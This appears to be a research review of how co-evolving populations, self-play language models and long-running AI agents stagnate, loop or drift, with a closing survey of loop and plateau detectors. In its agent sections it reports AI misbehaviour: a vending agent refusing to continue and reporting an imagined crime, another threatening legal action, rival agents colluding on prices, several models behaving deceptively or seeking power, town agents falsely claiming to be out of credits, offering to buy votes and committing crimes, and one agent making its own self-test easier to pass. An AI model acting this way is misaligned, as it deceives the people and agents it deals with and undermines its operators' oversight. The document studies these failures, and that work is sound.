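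In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon show how a population can lose a good solution. They evolved two populations of simulated creatures that competed for control of a cube over 500 generations, then compared champions from roughly every tenth generation. In one run, a champion from around generation 110 could beat every opposing champion in the sample, including those that evolved later. But a creature that scored slightly better against the opponent at the time replaced it. The opposing population then evolved a counter-strategy and took the lead, with creatures that the old champion could have beaten.

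They also tested champions against a wider pool of 150 opponents, 100 of which came from a different run. Two champions with perfect records in their own run beat nearly all of the pool, but others with perfect records did much worse. An agent's record against its own past opponents is therefore weak evidence of general ability, and opponents from an independent run make a better test.

### Training against past opponents

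The usual way to keep testing competitors against past opponents is a "hall of fame", which keeps the best individual from every generation as a possible opponent. When Nolfi and Floreano drew each robot's ten opponents at random from all previous generations, average performance in the master tournament rose steadily to near the maximum. The robots used the same kinds of strategy as before, but refined them instead of switching between them.

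The drawback is that current opponents make up a shrinking share of training. Cartlidge points out that the contest gradually becomes ordinary evolution against a fixed test, which can get stuck on a mediocre solution. The competitors may also overfit to their own history. Miconi and Channon note that in some of Nolfi and Floreano's conditions, robots evolved with a hall of fame lost to robots evolved without one, despite being better at beating their own ancestors.

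Nolfi and Floreano also got improvement without a hall of fame by giving the prey a wide-angle camera. They reasoned that the original prey saw too little to improve any one strategy for long, so they could respond to better predators only by switching strategies. With the camera, average performance rose over the generations, although the predators in the best run got worse over the last 20 generations. A cycling agent may therefore lack a tool or information that it needs to improve its current approach.

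### Choosing varied opponents

Past opponents help less if they all resemble each other. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) addresses this with a method called Generalist, which keeps 80 predators and 80 prey. In each phase, ten robots from one side train for 100 generations against ten opponents chosen so that different robots do well against each. The method then tests the trained robots against all 80 opponents, much as machine-learning researchers test on held-out data, and discards any that improved against the training ten but got worse overall.

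Simione and Nolfi evolved predator and prey robots for 150,000 generations, five times. With a plain method that held back no opponents, the robots kept adapting to their current rivals but made no detectable historical or global progress. With Generalist, global progress continued up to generation 80,000 for predators and 120,000 for prey. A simplified version that held opponents back but did not choose them for variety also made lasting global progress, though its robots did worse against those from the full method. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking robots against opponents outside the training set, and some from choosing opponents for variety.

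Nolfi's laboratory compared Generalist with three archive methods in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025). Each method had ten runs of 75 billion simulation steps. The researchers tested all 40 champion predators against all 40 champion prey. Predators scored higher for catching the prey sooner, and prey for surviving longer.

| Method | Predators | Prey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Archive of every generation's best | 0.282 | 0.511 |
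| Archive of up to 25,000, which drops weaker opponents | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| One archive filled by ten separate populations | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist, with no archive | 0.572 | 0.720 |

All four methods made global progress overall, but only Generalist did so without setbacks. The second method's advantage over the first was not statistically significant. Using ten populations helped significantly, probably because the opponents were more varied. Quality-diversity methods promote variety more directly by keeping the best solution of each kind.

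Variety takes computing time. Generalist has to keep testing its robots against the full set of opponents, and ten populations have to share the steps that one population could have used. Both methods did well even with this overhead counted in the budget, but they still left weaknesses. One Generalist predator, though generally effective, would spin harmlessly on the spot whenever a particular prey moved back and forth.

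### Holding back the stronger side

A larger or more varied set of opponents does little to help a learner that loses to all of them. Cartlidge studied this problem with a simple game in which each competitor is a string of 100 binary digits and the string with more 1s wins. On the favoured side, 90% of mutations produced a 1, compared with 50% on the other side. In a typical run, the two sides disengaged within 50 generations, with the weaker side losing every contest, and did not re-engage. The weaker side then drifted back towards 50 1s per string.

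Cartlidge's remedy is to change the favoured side's reward so that winning every contest earns less than losing a few. A moderate version of this change kept the two sides engaged for the whole run, and both reached higher scores than they would have alone. Introducing it after the sides had disengaged made no difference.

The limit also reduces the pressure to improve. Cartlidge measured this in a version of the game where a single population stayed engaged by playing against itself. The population reached an average of 99.1% ones with no limit, 94.8% with the moderate limit and 75.1% with a strong one. An operator should therefore hold the stronger side back only enough to keep the weaker side learning.

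Miconi and Channon avoid the trade-off by comparing two members of the same side against a common opponent. Even if both lose, the one that loses less badly counts as the winner. The method needs a graded score, so it would not help with tasks that an agent can only pass or fail.

Researchers have studied truces less. Cartlidge knew of no technique designed specifically to break them, but found that limiting the stronger side while maintaining diversity could help.

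### Language models that write their own exercises

The same problems now appear in language models that set and solve their own tasks. In R-Zero, a method from 2025, one copy of a model writes maths questions and another tries to answer them. The solver answers each question several times. If s is the share of answers that match the most common one, the writer's reward is min(s, 1 − s), which is highest when s is one half. Questions worded like others in the same batch reduce the writer's reward. The solver then trains on the new questions, treating its own most common answer as correct.

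In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Its average score on seven maths benchmarks rose from 42.6 before training to 49.1 after three rounds, then fell almost all the way back, to 42.9, after five. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, also peaked early but kept some of its gain.

Li and colleagues blame what they call a "diversity illusion". The share of questions that another model judged equivalent to earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%, even as the writer's repetition penalty kept falling, which made the questions look more varied. The penalty ignored previous rounds, so the writer could reuse old questions. It also compared only wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits could count as different from one about cars and wheels even if the solution was the same.

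Their remedy, like a hall of fame, stores past questions, and it penalises the writer for producing similar ones. To compare reasoning instead of wording, a model turns each question into a short program that solves it, and the method measures how similar the programs are. The solver also revisits some old questions so that it doesn't forget earlier skills. With these changes, Qwen3-4B improved in every round and reached 52.6. It reached 49.6 without the memory-based part and 50.5 without the comparison of reasoning. The remedy reduced repetition, but more than half of the new questions still repeated earlier ones.

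Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, also found that R-Zero's questions narrowed, mostly between the first and second rounds. They argue that the rules of a game force a player to find really difficult positions, whereas a question writer can earn its reward with a few templates that happen to confuse the solver. They blocked a random 25% of the writer's vocabulary in each batch so it couldn't rely on fixed phrases. After five rounds, the 8B solver averaged 43.8, compared with 39.4 without blocking. The 4B solver's average fell from 38.3 to 36.5, but blocking only 15% raised it to 39.3. The smaller model apparently couldn't write well with so many words missing.

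Even without blocking, Dineen and colleagues' solvers ended training with higher scores than the untrained models, so narrower questions do not always erase earlier gains. This may be partly because their version of R-Zero trained the solver on the writer's stated answer instead of the solver's most common answer.

Both experiments changed the method from the beginning, so they offer ways to avoid a plateau but did not test whether the same changes would help a model recover once it had declined. Cartlidge's disengaged populations are a reason to make the changes early.

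A reliable judge of the answers does not solve the problem either. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) used Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. The problem writer still ended up producing degenerate problems unless it worked from problems the solver had not yet solved and a third copy of the model judged the quality of its output. The solver could also stall the process when its attempts became too alike, because the writer could then run out of useful feedback, much as in disengagement. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the model's outputs narrowed more slowly when only the solver kept learning, but a writer that never learns can't adapt its questions as the solver improves.

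The problem is even harder for tasks with no definite right answer, such as interpreting a metaphor. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that the writer then cannot reliably judge difficulty, and may swing between trivial tasks and ones too hard to teach the solver anything. It lists this problem and the loss of variety as open research questions.

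## What language-model agents do when left running

Unlike the models that trained for a reward by setting and solving their own exercises, two copies of a model in free conversation have no reward or task, so any pattern they settle into must come from the model, the opening prompt and the conversation so far. Free conversation is therefore a convenient place to look for attractors, which are patterns that a system tends to reach from many starting points and then stays in.

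### Two copies in conversation

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, in which two copies of the model talked to each other. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, report that more than 90% of these conversations followed the same pattern. The copies started by discussing philosophy, then thanked each other, and ended up exchanging symbols from a tiny vocabulary. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

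Other models settle into different patterns. In February 2026, researchers tested a range of models by having two copies of each talk for 30 turns, starting from five prompts that invited them to discuss anything. GPT-5.2 tended to pick a big question, design a framework for governing it, and refine the framework for the rest of the conversation. Grok drifted into incoherent strings of words. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others. In one conversation, two copies of it discussed their own self-awareness, said goodbye, and exchanged several empty messages before one remarked that exchanging silence was also a loop.

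Giving the models a specific topic did not always help. Two copies of GPT-5.2 that started by discussing climbing ended up repeating the same line to each other about how gyms grade their routes. The researchers also told GPT-5.2 not to design frameworks or systems. It chatted normally at first, but by turn 22 it was building a decision procedure again. Combining the topic with the prohibition kept the conversation on climbing in all three runs, although it narrowed to diagnosing exactly how a climber falls.

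Recognising the loop did not end it either. In a conversation with Grok, Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out that the two were only reworking their own output. Grok agreed, and they went on to exchange the same few symbols.

These patterns come from a handful of conversations per model, and mostly from someone reading the transcripts for similarities. Ko and Geiping tried to measure the patterns.

### Measuring where conversations end

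Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, with one model arguing for and the other against. Some pairs were copies of the same model, and others were two different models. An embedding program turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers, with similar numbers for replies with similar meanings. Ko and Geiping subtracted the average for each topic, which left mostly differences in how the models talked. They called a model's last reply in a debate its endpoint.

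When models debated copies of themselves, the conversations started close together and moved apart over successive turns. The same thing happened when both copies were neutral discussants. Selected debates ended in similar places when Ko and Geiping repeated them.

They also calculated a "basin separation score" for each model. Write s for an endpoint, n for a model's number of endpoints and μ for their average. Then for model A:

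- Spread: W(A) = (1/n_A) × Σᵢ ‖s_A,i − μ_A‖²
- Distance to model B: d²(A, B) = (1/(n_A n_B)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖s_A,i − s_B,j‖²
- Basin separation: S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A), where B is whichever other model gives the smallest distance

Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take any score above 1 to mean that a model's endpoints are separate from its nearest neighbour's. But the formula can't produce a score below 1, because the average squared distance between two sets of points equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. Suppose two models both have endpoints at 0 and 2 on a line. Each has a spread of 1, and the four squared distances between their endpoints are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. The score is 2, even though the two models' endpoints are identical.

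Four of the eight models scored below 2. Their endpoints may still be separable in 384 dimensions, but this score does not establish that. Better evidence for model-specific habits is that the conversations move apart over time and the models differ in recognisable ways. When another model rated the debates for conversational traits from 0 to 1, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, well above any other model. Grok 4.1 rebutted its partner most often.

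Ko and Geiping then paired different models. They measured how far each model moved from its usual endpoint (0) towards the endpoint its partner reached with a copy of itself (1). Claude Haiku moved least, averaging 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, averaging 0.67. Values near the middle are hard to interpret, because a reply unrelated to either endpoint would also score about one half on average. GPT-4.1 nano's figure also seems to rest on a single partner, GPT-4o mini. The finding about Haiku is more solid because it comes from five partners. Haiku mostly kept its usual behaviour, and its partners began commenting on the conversation more than they did with their own copies.

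When paired, two different models ended on average 24% closer together than their usual endpoints were, though results ranged from 68% closer to slightly further apart. An operator who pairs different models to keep a conversation varied may therefore find that one takes on the other's habits.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that models copy from their own context. A language model writes by predicting how a text will continue, and a phrase that has already appeared is often a good guess. This fits the finding that a failed tool call in the record makes small models more likely to write the same call again. Ko and Geiping also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025), in which a model paraphrased a text and then repeatedly paraphrased its own output. The text settled into a stable two-step cycle, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the way next-word prediction reinforces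 itself. Such a cycle doesn't need a long memory. If the model rewords sentence A as B and sentence B as A, it will alternate between them for as long as the paraphrasing continues.

Copying explains why a conversation stays in a loop much better than it explains which loop it enters. The February conversations all started from the same five prompts, but GPT-5.2 ended up with governance frameworks and Grok with word salad.

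Amplification might explain the difference. On this view, which Ko and Geiping credit to the writer Scott Alexander, each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies. A tendency that grew by 10% per turn would be more than seventeen times as strong after 30 turns. This fits Opus 4's progression from philosophy to effusive thanks, and it would mean that where a conversation ends up depends on whatever small bias the model started with.

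Some biases do not grow, however. After each turn, Ko and Geiping had the models fill in a questionnaire about their own position on the topic, scored from 1 to 5. Copies without assigned sides settled at a level typical of their model and did not become steadily more extreme. In debates between different models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to soften their assigned side. The scores are self-reported, and 20 turns may be too few to show a slow effect. Even so, amplification looks more plausible for gratitude and mood than for opinions.

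A third explanation is that the trained assistant character weakens. Developers train a model to behave as a helpful assistant, and a human user's requests keep prompting that behaviour. Without a user, the model may start to behave differently. According to Ko and Geiping, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a direction in models' internal activity, the "Assistant Axis", along which models drift in long conversations, especially when they reflect on themselves. An older model, LLaMA-2-70B, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

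The weakening of the assistant character may well explain the mystical endings, but other loops consist entirely of assistant behaviour. The two copies of GPT-5.2 kept offering each other a tailored plan if the other would describe its job. The loops also varied across checkpoints of OLMo, an open model whose developers release versions from different stages of training. At one early stage, when the model had learned mainly by imitating example answers, every conversation ended up repeating courtesies and offers of help word for word. The next stage, which trained it on preferences between answers, brought more variety. Late in the final stage, reinforcement learning, most conversations turned into calm, meditative fragments. Training clearly changes the loop, but a weakened assistant character can't be the general cause, because the early OLMo loops consisted of assistant behaviour.

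Copying is the best-supported explanation for verbatim loops. The other two explanations fit particular models, and none of these experiments disabled one mechanism while leaving the others intact.

### The instruction can decide the outcome

The operator's prompt also matters. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran a small model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, in two 50-step loops, feeding each output back in as the next input. Both loops began with the same sentence about music connecting people. In one loop, the model had to make the sentence slightly more fluent while preserving its meaning. In the other, it had to summarise the text and then negate the main idea in an abstract way.

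Tacheny compared the sentences using a similarity measure adjusted to match human judgements, where 1 means two sentences are identical in meaning. In the rewriting loop, consecutive sentences scored between 0.82 and 0.95, and from step 21 on, the sentences stayed in one tight cluster. In the negation loop, consecutive sentences mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, similarity to the original sentence was usually below 0.2, and no cluster formed.

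Tacheny concludes that the prompt, not the model, controls whether a loop contracts or keeps exploring. That claim is too broad for a test of one model and one starting sentence, and an instruction to negate everything would be expected to keep the text changing. The changes weren't useful either, because the negation loop, like the television that keeps changing channels, produced sentences with little connection to what came before.

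Tacheny saw no oscillation, but this may not conflict with the two-step paraphrase cycles, because the measure probably couldn't have detected such cycles. Two paraphrases that alternate forever have nearly the same meaning, so they would count as a single stable cluster.

### Agents with a memory and no task

Szeider gave six models tools and a persistent memory, and told them "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each model ran three times, for ten cycles per run. The agents could store notes and send messages to a human operator, but could not act on the outside world.

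Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three kinds. In seven, the agent set itself a project and worked through it. In four, it ran experiments on its own behaviour, and in the other seven it philosophised about its own nature. What the agent did depended heavily on the model. It pursued a project in all six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, and philosophised in all three with Claude Opus 4.1. Only Grok 4 produced one run of each kind.

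One o3 agent began by recalling what it knew about ant colonies. It proposed an algorithm in which simulated ants mark bad routes as well as good ones, worked out some of the mathematics, and wrote a program to test it. In the tenth cycle it checked the program line by line and found four bugs. The agent was not stagnating, but it had no way to run the program, so it could only use its own reasoning to judge whether the algorithm worked.

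In a more concerning case, a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator, but it read its notes instead. The agent called this a "fascinating result" and switched to predicting only the general category of its next action. That was much easier to get right, so a success would have revealed less.

The setup probably encouraged some of this introspection. The prompt described the agent as designed for "continuous exploration" and as existing in cycles. The operator also had some influence. Opus agents sent an average of 7.7 messages per run, compared with 0.7 for o3. One Opus agent changed direction after the operator questioned a link it had drawn to Gödel's theorems.

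Szeider's scaffold also warned agents when their reflections became too similar from one cycle to the next. These warnings were rare, but the runs lasted only ten cycles, which is a short time for repetition to develop.

### A simple business that falls apart

*Vending-Bench* gave agents a task with a clear measure of success. Each agent ran one simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day. It could send up to 2,000 messages, and at any time it saw only the most recent 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, plus whatever it looked up in its notes. The table gives averages over five runs per model.

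| Model | Final net worth | Days until sales stopped | Days until memory was full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | 25 | 111 |

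A person with no prior knowledge of the task finished a single attempt with a net worth of $844 and was still selling at the end.

Most breakdowns began when an agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived. When it tried to stock the machine, it got an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents treated the error as a crisis. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent that complained about "unauthorized" fees then reported a cybercrime to the FBI and refused to continue. A Claude 3.5 Haiku agent wrote to its supplier every day, threatening legal action, and shortened its deadline from 30 days to one second. An o3-mini agent spent about 1,300 messages typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them.

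These runs seem to combine copying and amplification. Each angry email joined the history the agent read before writing the next one. New information could occasionally break the pattern. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared its business dead, wrote hundreds of messages complaining about its existence, then rechecked the date on an old email and found that the goods had arrived. It restocked the machine and made some sales.

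Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Language models often get worse as their input grows, but Vending-Bench concludes that this can't fully explain why sales stopped.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears because it depends on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, long before its memory filled up on day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.8. That would not prove that a full memory causes breakdowns either, since an agent that writes a lot each day both fills its memory and uses up its 2,000 messages sooner.

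Other, better evidence makes it unlikely that the agents failed mainly because they forgot things. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory was full. GPT-4o mini also did worse when it was given more memory.

Without the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and tended to get stuck waiting for the next day, even though the task should have been easier. A small running cost may push an agent to act, but the evidence is only suggestive because each setting had just five runs and their results varied widely.

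### What has changed since 2025

Newer models rarely seem to fail this badly. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder successor in which agents run the business for a full simulated year and deal with adversarial suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished the year with an average of $11,182 in a competitive version. The rules differ too much for a direct comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's $2,218, but a model that loses track of the task after 102 days would struggle to finish with $11,182.

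The designers have shifted their attention from incoherence to misconduct. An agent can stay coherent for a year and still pursue its goal in ways its operator would not accept. In the same competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in several Claude models. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors, but the later Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8.

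Stagnation has also become less dramatic. In the AutoVend simulation, all 15 runs ended with more assets than they started with, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat Shi and colleagues' simple rule-based program, which it did in all three of its runs. The other models kept working but worked inefficiently. One DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agent visited the same campus machine on two consecutive days, paying 35 yuan each time. The machine had earned about 5 yuan in gross profit between the visits, and the agent added four items on the second.

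### Fifteen days in a simulated town

A vending agent mostly works alone, but *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents at a time in a simulated town with more than 40 locations and 120 tools. The agents had roles such as scientist or conflict mediator, but no common task. They needed energy to stay alive, and could propose and vote on laws. Rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but the simulator did not prevent them.

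Akkil and colleagues ran five such towns for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mix of all four models. The starting conditions were otherwise identical.

| Town | Survivors | Crimes | Votes | Standard tools used by at least three agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332, with 98% in favour | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose steadily throughout | Moderate number, with real dissent | 77% |
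| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Rose fast until everyone died | Few, mostly in favour | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | None | 21% |
| Mixed | 3 | Rose fast, then levelled off | The most, closely split | 82% |

The agents in the Claude town were the most conformist. They added 32 articles to their constitution and almost never voted against anything. Grok's agents were the most erratic, and all died within four days. GPT-5-mini's agents hardly coordinated and also died out.

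It is harder to tell whether behaviour became repetitive, because none of the eleven indicators that Akkil and colleagues tracked measures repetition. The figures for tools and locations are totals for the whole run, so a town whose agents tried everything in the first week and then settled into a routine would score the same as one whose agents kept exploring. The agents do seem to have invented little. They could write new tools and add them to their town's collection, but the five towns added only two in total, which agents used nine times altogether.

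Akkil and colleagues also describe the outcomes as a few distinct attractors rather than points along a continuum, but five towns are too few to tell which description is right. Two of the five went extinct, and an extinct town stays extinct whatever its agents were like, so those two could not have moved to another outcome afterwards.

### What the agents did and what they said

A language model searched the logs for deception by the agents, and Akkil and colleagues checked each flagged case against the town's records of credits, votes and actions. They confirmed only 12 of 28 cases in the mixed town and 5 of 16 in the Gemini town. Some of the rejected cases were truthful reports of thefts.

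Claude's agents committed no crimes, but the check confirmed more deceptions in their town than in any other. In 18 cases, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down without help, when the ledger showed it still had credits.

Promises often went unfulfilled, and no bribe was completed. Grok's agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, but the check confirmed only two such trades across all five towns, and the recipient refunded one of them.

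The mixed town was an especially clear case of false progress. Its survivors approved a proposal to create a new agent called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented. Lux never appeared, but the survivors spent several days on a welcome protocol, a project to restore the town's founding history, and a published letter explaining why the arrival would change everything. The town also published more posts than any other, so a count of posts or approved proposals would have made it look like it was thriving, even though a list of its residents would have shown only three survivors and no newcomer.

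### Drift, or habits that were there from the start?

Drift means that behaviour changes during a run, so a model can have a strong habit without drifting. Szeider's agents mostly chose their kind of activity in the first cycle or two. In the Gemini town, the total number of crimes rose in nearly a straight line, so the crime rate hardly changed.

The mixed town comes closer to showing drift. Akkil and colleagues argue that agents adopt the norms of those around them, and point out that Grok's agents broke rules in 0.4% of their actions there, compared with 4.6% in their own town. They may be right, but the agents also lived through very different events in the two towns, which could explain the difference. The evidence that good behaviour erodes is much weaker, since Claude's agents went from no crimes to three, in 8,168 actions. Crime in the mixed town levelled off, which may be because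 the remaining agents became more restrained or because seven of the ten agents died during the run.

Ko and Geiping's debates provide better evidence of drift, because the conversations started out similar and moved apart. Vending-Bench does too, because o3-mini agents that had been trading sensibly later spent long periods just waiting for the next day. But in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best run, the agent followed much the same strategy from beginning to end.

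Most of these runs are short or lack a real task. The conversations lasted 20 or 30 turns and Szeider's runs ten cycles. The towns ran for 15 days without a common goal, and the original vending runs covered months of simulated time in five to ten hours. None of these studies followed an agent through months of real work, with feedback such as customer complaints and program failures. That feedback might correct an agent's habits or give it more errors to fixate on. For now, an operator can expect an idle agent to fall back on its model's habits, but has little basis for predicting how quickly a busy one will drift.

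## Detecting loops, plateaus and false progress

Because nobody can yet predict how quickly a busy agent will drift, its operator has to watch for drift. The least demanding detectors only compare log entries, while the most demanding one needs a measurement that the agent cannot influence and that someone has to build separately for each job.

An invented 20-step run shows what each detector catches. The agent has to train a small model and publish a table of results. It hasn't been told that the date in row 8 is invalid in European format and the date in row 3 is invalid in US format.

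| Steps | Action | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4 | Lists the files, reads the settings, edits them, starts the training job | All succeed |
| 5–10 | Checks the job six times | A different progress figure each time, then "finished" |
| 11–12 | Reads the results, writes the table with European dates | Error in row 8 |
| 13, 15, 17 | Switches to US dates | Error in row 3 |
| 14, 16, 18 | Switches to European dates | Error in row 8 |
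| 19–20 | Corrects row 8 by hand, publishes the table | Both succeed |

Steps 5–10 are a legitimate wait, and steps 13–18 are a real loop.

### Repeated calls

The simplest rule flags three identical tool calls in a row. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used it to measure the loop rates mentioned earlier, 12.4% and 28.9%, for two models attempting cybersecurity puzzles. On the invented run, the rule raises a false alarm at step 7. It also misses the loop, because the agent never makes the same call twice in a row while looping.

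*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a scaffold with a longer memory. It turns each call into a short fingerprint and keeps the last 20. When a fingerprint appears for the third time, the scaffold skips the call and warns the model to try something else. This would catch the loop at step 17. But it would also flag the repeated checks the agent makes while waiting for its job, and skipping those would keep the agent from finding out that the job had finished.

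A better fix is to compare results as well. *DeLoop* counts a step as looping only if an earlier step made the same call and got exactly the same result. The six checks all return different results, so the rule ignores them and flags the loop at step 15. However, it would also have flagged the wait if the training job had made no visible progress between two checks. It would have missed the loop if the error message had included a time stamp, because every result would have been unique.

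### Repeated reasoning

An agent can vary its commands while following the same failed plan, so some detectors compare the reasoning it writes before each action. Jaccard similarity treats two texts as sets of words, A and B, and divides the number of words they share by the number of different words they contain between them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Seah and colleagues flagged consecutive reasoning steps that scored above 75%. In one case, an agent wrote on two consecutive turns that it was giving up because the system did not respond to its tool calls.

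Suppose the agent in the invented run writes "The job is still running, so I will check again" before each check from step 6 on. These texts score 100%, so the detector raises a false alarm. During the loop, the agent alternates between "Row 8 fails, so I will try the US format" and "Row 3 fails, so I will try the European format". The two sentences share 8 of their 12 distinct words and score 67%, so the detector misses the loop. Comparing each text with the one two steps earlier would catch it, but the operator would have to guess the loop's length in advance. A model that rephrased its plan each time could avoid detection by either version.

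The two models that Seah and colleagues tested failed in different ways. One repeated calls in 12.4% of attempts and exceeded the reasoning threshold in 3.6%. The other repeated calls in 28.9% of attempts but exceeded the reasoning threshold in 55.3%. Using either detector alone would have been misleading about one of the models.

### Returns to the same state

*TIDE* (2026) follows the state of the environment, such as the positions of the pieces in a puzzle. A cycle begins in one state and ends when the environment first returns to it. An action that changes nothing is a cycle by itself. A cycle counts as a loop if it immediately repeats the one before, with the same states and actions. Counting each action once:

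Loop Ratio = actions spent in loops / all actions

The first pass round a cycle doesn't count, because the agent may learn from it and then take another path.

The Loop Ratio depends on what the operator includes in the state. If the state consists only of the settings and the table, none of the six checks changes it, so the last five count as loops. The real loop adds four more steps, because steps 15–18 repeat the cycle in steps 13–14. The ratio is therefore (5 + 4)/20 = 45%. If the state also includes the job's progress, the checks no longer count as loops and the ratio drops to 4/20 = 20%.

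Including too much in the state, such as a clock or a growing log, is also a problem because the state then never recurs and the ratio is always zero. The definition misses an agent that alternates between rerunning a failing test and rereading a file, because each action is a cycle by itself and differs from the one before. It would miss the vending agent that repeated the same mistake five days later, too.

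*TIDE* measured 17 models in five environments. In FrozenLake, a puzzle about crossing a grid without falling into holes, the ratio ranged from zero for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 63.3% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The larger of two Qwen3 models had a ratio of 37.7% in FrozenLake, compared with 32.0% for the smaller, and the larger of two Llama models also looped more. These results contradict *TIDE*'s conclusion that larger models consistently loop less than smaller ones in the same family. Some runs made little progress despite a low ratio.

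### Falling variety

Entropy measures how varied a set of actions is. If pᵢ is the share of recent actions that are of type i, then:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy of the last six actions is about 2.6 bits if all six are different. At step 10 of the invented run, during the wait, it is 0 because all six are identical checks. At step 18, during the loop, it is 1 bit because they are split evenly between two actions. An alarm that fires below 1.5 bits would catch the loop but falsely flag the wait. Any threshold that catches the loop would also flag the wait, because the wait has lower entropy.

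In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues calculate entropy from the probabilities that the model gave to the words of each action. This entropy can fall while the actions still differ, because the model is becoming more certain of what to do next. Their detector uses the Mann–Whitney U test to compare a recent stretch of the run with runs that did not loop. The test ranks the values from both groups together and checks whether one group ranks lower than chance would explain. The two groups began to diverge tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition started.

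That makes it the only one of these detectors that could warn well before a loop begins. But it needs access to the model's probabilities, and an agent that has become good at a routine job might look much like one about to loop.

High entropy does not guarantee progress either. Seah and colleagues raised one model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, from 0.55 to 1.15. The number of distinct tool messages rose by about 142%, while the average score fell by 39%. *RAGEN-2* describes another failure that entropy misses. When agents are trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with many turns, their reasoning can stay varied but turn into boilerplate that no longer depends on the input. A measure of how well the reasoning for different inputs can be told apart predicted final performance far better than entropy did.

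The table shows how the detectors perform on the invented run.

| Detector | Legitimate wait | Real loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three identical calls in a row | False alarm | Missed |
| Same call with the same result | No alarm | Caught |
| Reasoning more than 75% similar | False alarm | Missed |
| Loop Ratio, with only settings and table in the state | False alarm | Caught |
| Loop Ratio, with job progress added to the state | No alarm | Caught |
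| Entropy below 1.5 bits | False alarm | Caught |

The two versions that get both cases right know something about the job: what each check returned, or how far the training had got.

### No gain in an outside measure

None of these detectors would notice an agent that did something new every day and achieved nothing. For that, the operator needs an outside measure, such as sales, passing tests or published tables. Let B(t) be the best value the agent has reached by time t. The agent has plateaued if

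B(t) − B(t − k) < δ

where k is how long the operator is willing to wait and δ is the smallest gain worth having. The operator should watch the current value too, because the best value so far stays level while performance gets worse.

Choosing k and δ is the hard part. If a shop averages 100 sales a week, its weekly sales will typically vary by about 10 through chance alone, so one week's figures can't reveal a real gain of 5%. A small k would also flag an agent whose current work will only improve results later.

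*TIDE* measures how quickly an agent succeeds when it attempts many separate tasks. P(t) is the share of tasks solved within t turns, and the score is the average height of that curve up to a chosen limit. Suppose two agents each solve 80% of their tasks within a four-turn limit. An agent that solves that 80% on the first turn scores 0.70, while one that solves it on the fourth scores 0.10, even though their final success rates are the same.

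The activity statistics from artificial life can add whether new behaviour lasts, but they don't measure whether it is useful.

### How often agents loop

Published loop rates are hard to compare because each study defines a loop differently. Duan and colleagues report loops in 26.7% and 13.7% of runs for two models working in a terminal. *DeLoop* counts a single repeated call with the same result as a loop, and found loops in 29.0% of runs by the small model Qwen3-8B. That figure rose to 57.3% when the scaffold summarised older parts of the history to save space.

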